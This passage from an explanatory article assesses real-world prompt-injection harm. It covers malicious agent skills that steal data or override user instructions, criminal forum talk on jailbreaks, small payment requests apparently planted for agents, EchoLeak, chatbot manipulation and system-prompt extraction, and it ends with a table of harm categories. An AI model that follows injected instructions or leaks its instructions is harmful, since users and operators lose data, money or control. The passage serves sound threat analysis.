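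The requests Zscaler found were for about $1 to $5, and one of its directors suspects that the attackers wanted to avoid fraud alerts and stay below agents' spending limits. If so, the dealer would need a limit on total spending as well as on each payment.

### Criminal tools and forum talk

Criminals also attack agents through the add-ons people install. The security company ESET examined 900,000 agent skills. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. Some of the malicious skills steal data, some install other harmful software, and some override the user's instructions. Part of the increase may come from growth in the number of skills or from better detection, and a published skill may have no users.

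A malicious skill also differs from a planted review because the user installs it deliberately and it may contain ordinary program code. If that code steals the files itself, training the model to ignore strangers' instructions won't help much.

Forum posts are even weaker evidence, because they show interest rather than success. The threat intelligence company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Jailbreaking remained the largest AI topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters. Combined mentions of agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67%, but the rise for injection alone could be larger or smaller. The seller of the tool that runs on stolen keys claimed 1,072 findings on 199 scanned computers, but Bitsight couldn't verify this.

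### From demonstrations to losses

A laboratory demonstration, a flaw in a real product and a confirmed loss support different claims. Geiping and colleagues' refund attack is a demonstration because no customer was involved. EchoLeak and the Bunq case are flaws in real products, so an outsider could have attacked real customers before the fix. Confirming a loss requires an identifiable victim or a payment that matches the attack.

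By that standard, the confirmed harm so far is mostly of the less serious kinds. Visitors got the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to make silly promises, and students extracted Bing Chat's genuine instructions. For stolen files and hijacked payments, the evidence is mostly of flaws and attempts. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice confirmed that 40 filings contained hidden text, but not that it changed any ruling. Similarly, OWASP admits that recorded incidents alone would not put prompt injection in its top ten.

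At least two explanations may be partly true. Attackers may still find ordinary phishing and stolen passwords easier, which would fit Google's finding that they rarely use the published methods. Some attacks may also succeed unnoticed. An EchoLeak victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and statements that nobody exploited a flaw usually come from the company that made the product or the researchers who found the flaw. Unnoticed success is more plausible for extraction than for denial of service, because an outage is hard to miss.

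| Category | Who loses | What they lose | Can they undo it? | When do they notice? | Evidence outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The operator | Reputation, or a little money | The output stops, but screenshots remain | Quickly, if the attacker publishes the result | Forced replies from live chatbots |
| Extraction | The operator, or the people the data describes | Secrecy | Passwords can change; personal facts stay known | Late or never | Genuine system prompts; flaws exposing private files, with no known victims |
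| Misdirection of a person | The reader, or someone affected by the reader's decision | Correct information, and sometimes money | Sometimes, if the reader finds out in time | When a payment or decision turns out wrong | Hidden text in filings and on web pages; no proven effect on a ruling |
| Misdirection of a program | The user or the operator | Money, or correct records | Bookings usually, payments sometimes, sent emails never | When someone checks the record | Payment requests on live sites; no payment matched to them |
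| Denial of service | The operator and its customers | Money, time or service | Service returns; spent money doesn't | Minutes for an outage, weeks for a slowly growing bill | Thousands of disruptive texts on web pages; little evidence of their effect |
| Combined, as in EchoLeak | The company and the people in its files | Secrecy, and later perhaps money | The company can close the flaw but can't recover the data | Possibly never | Repeated flaws in Copilot and similar products; no known victims |
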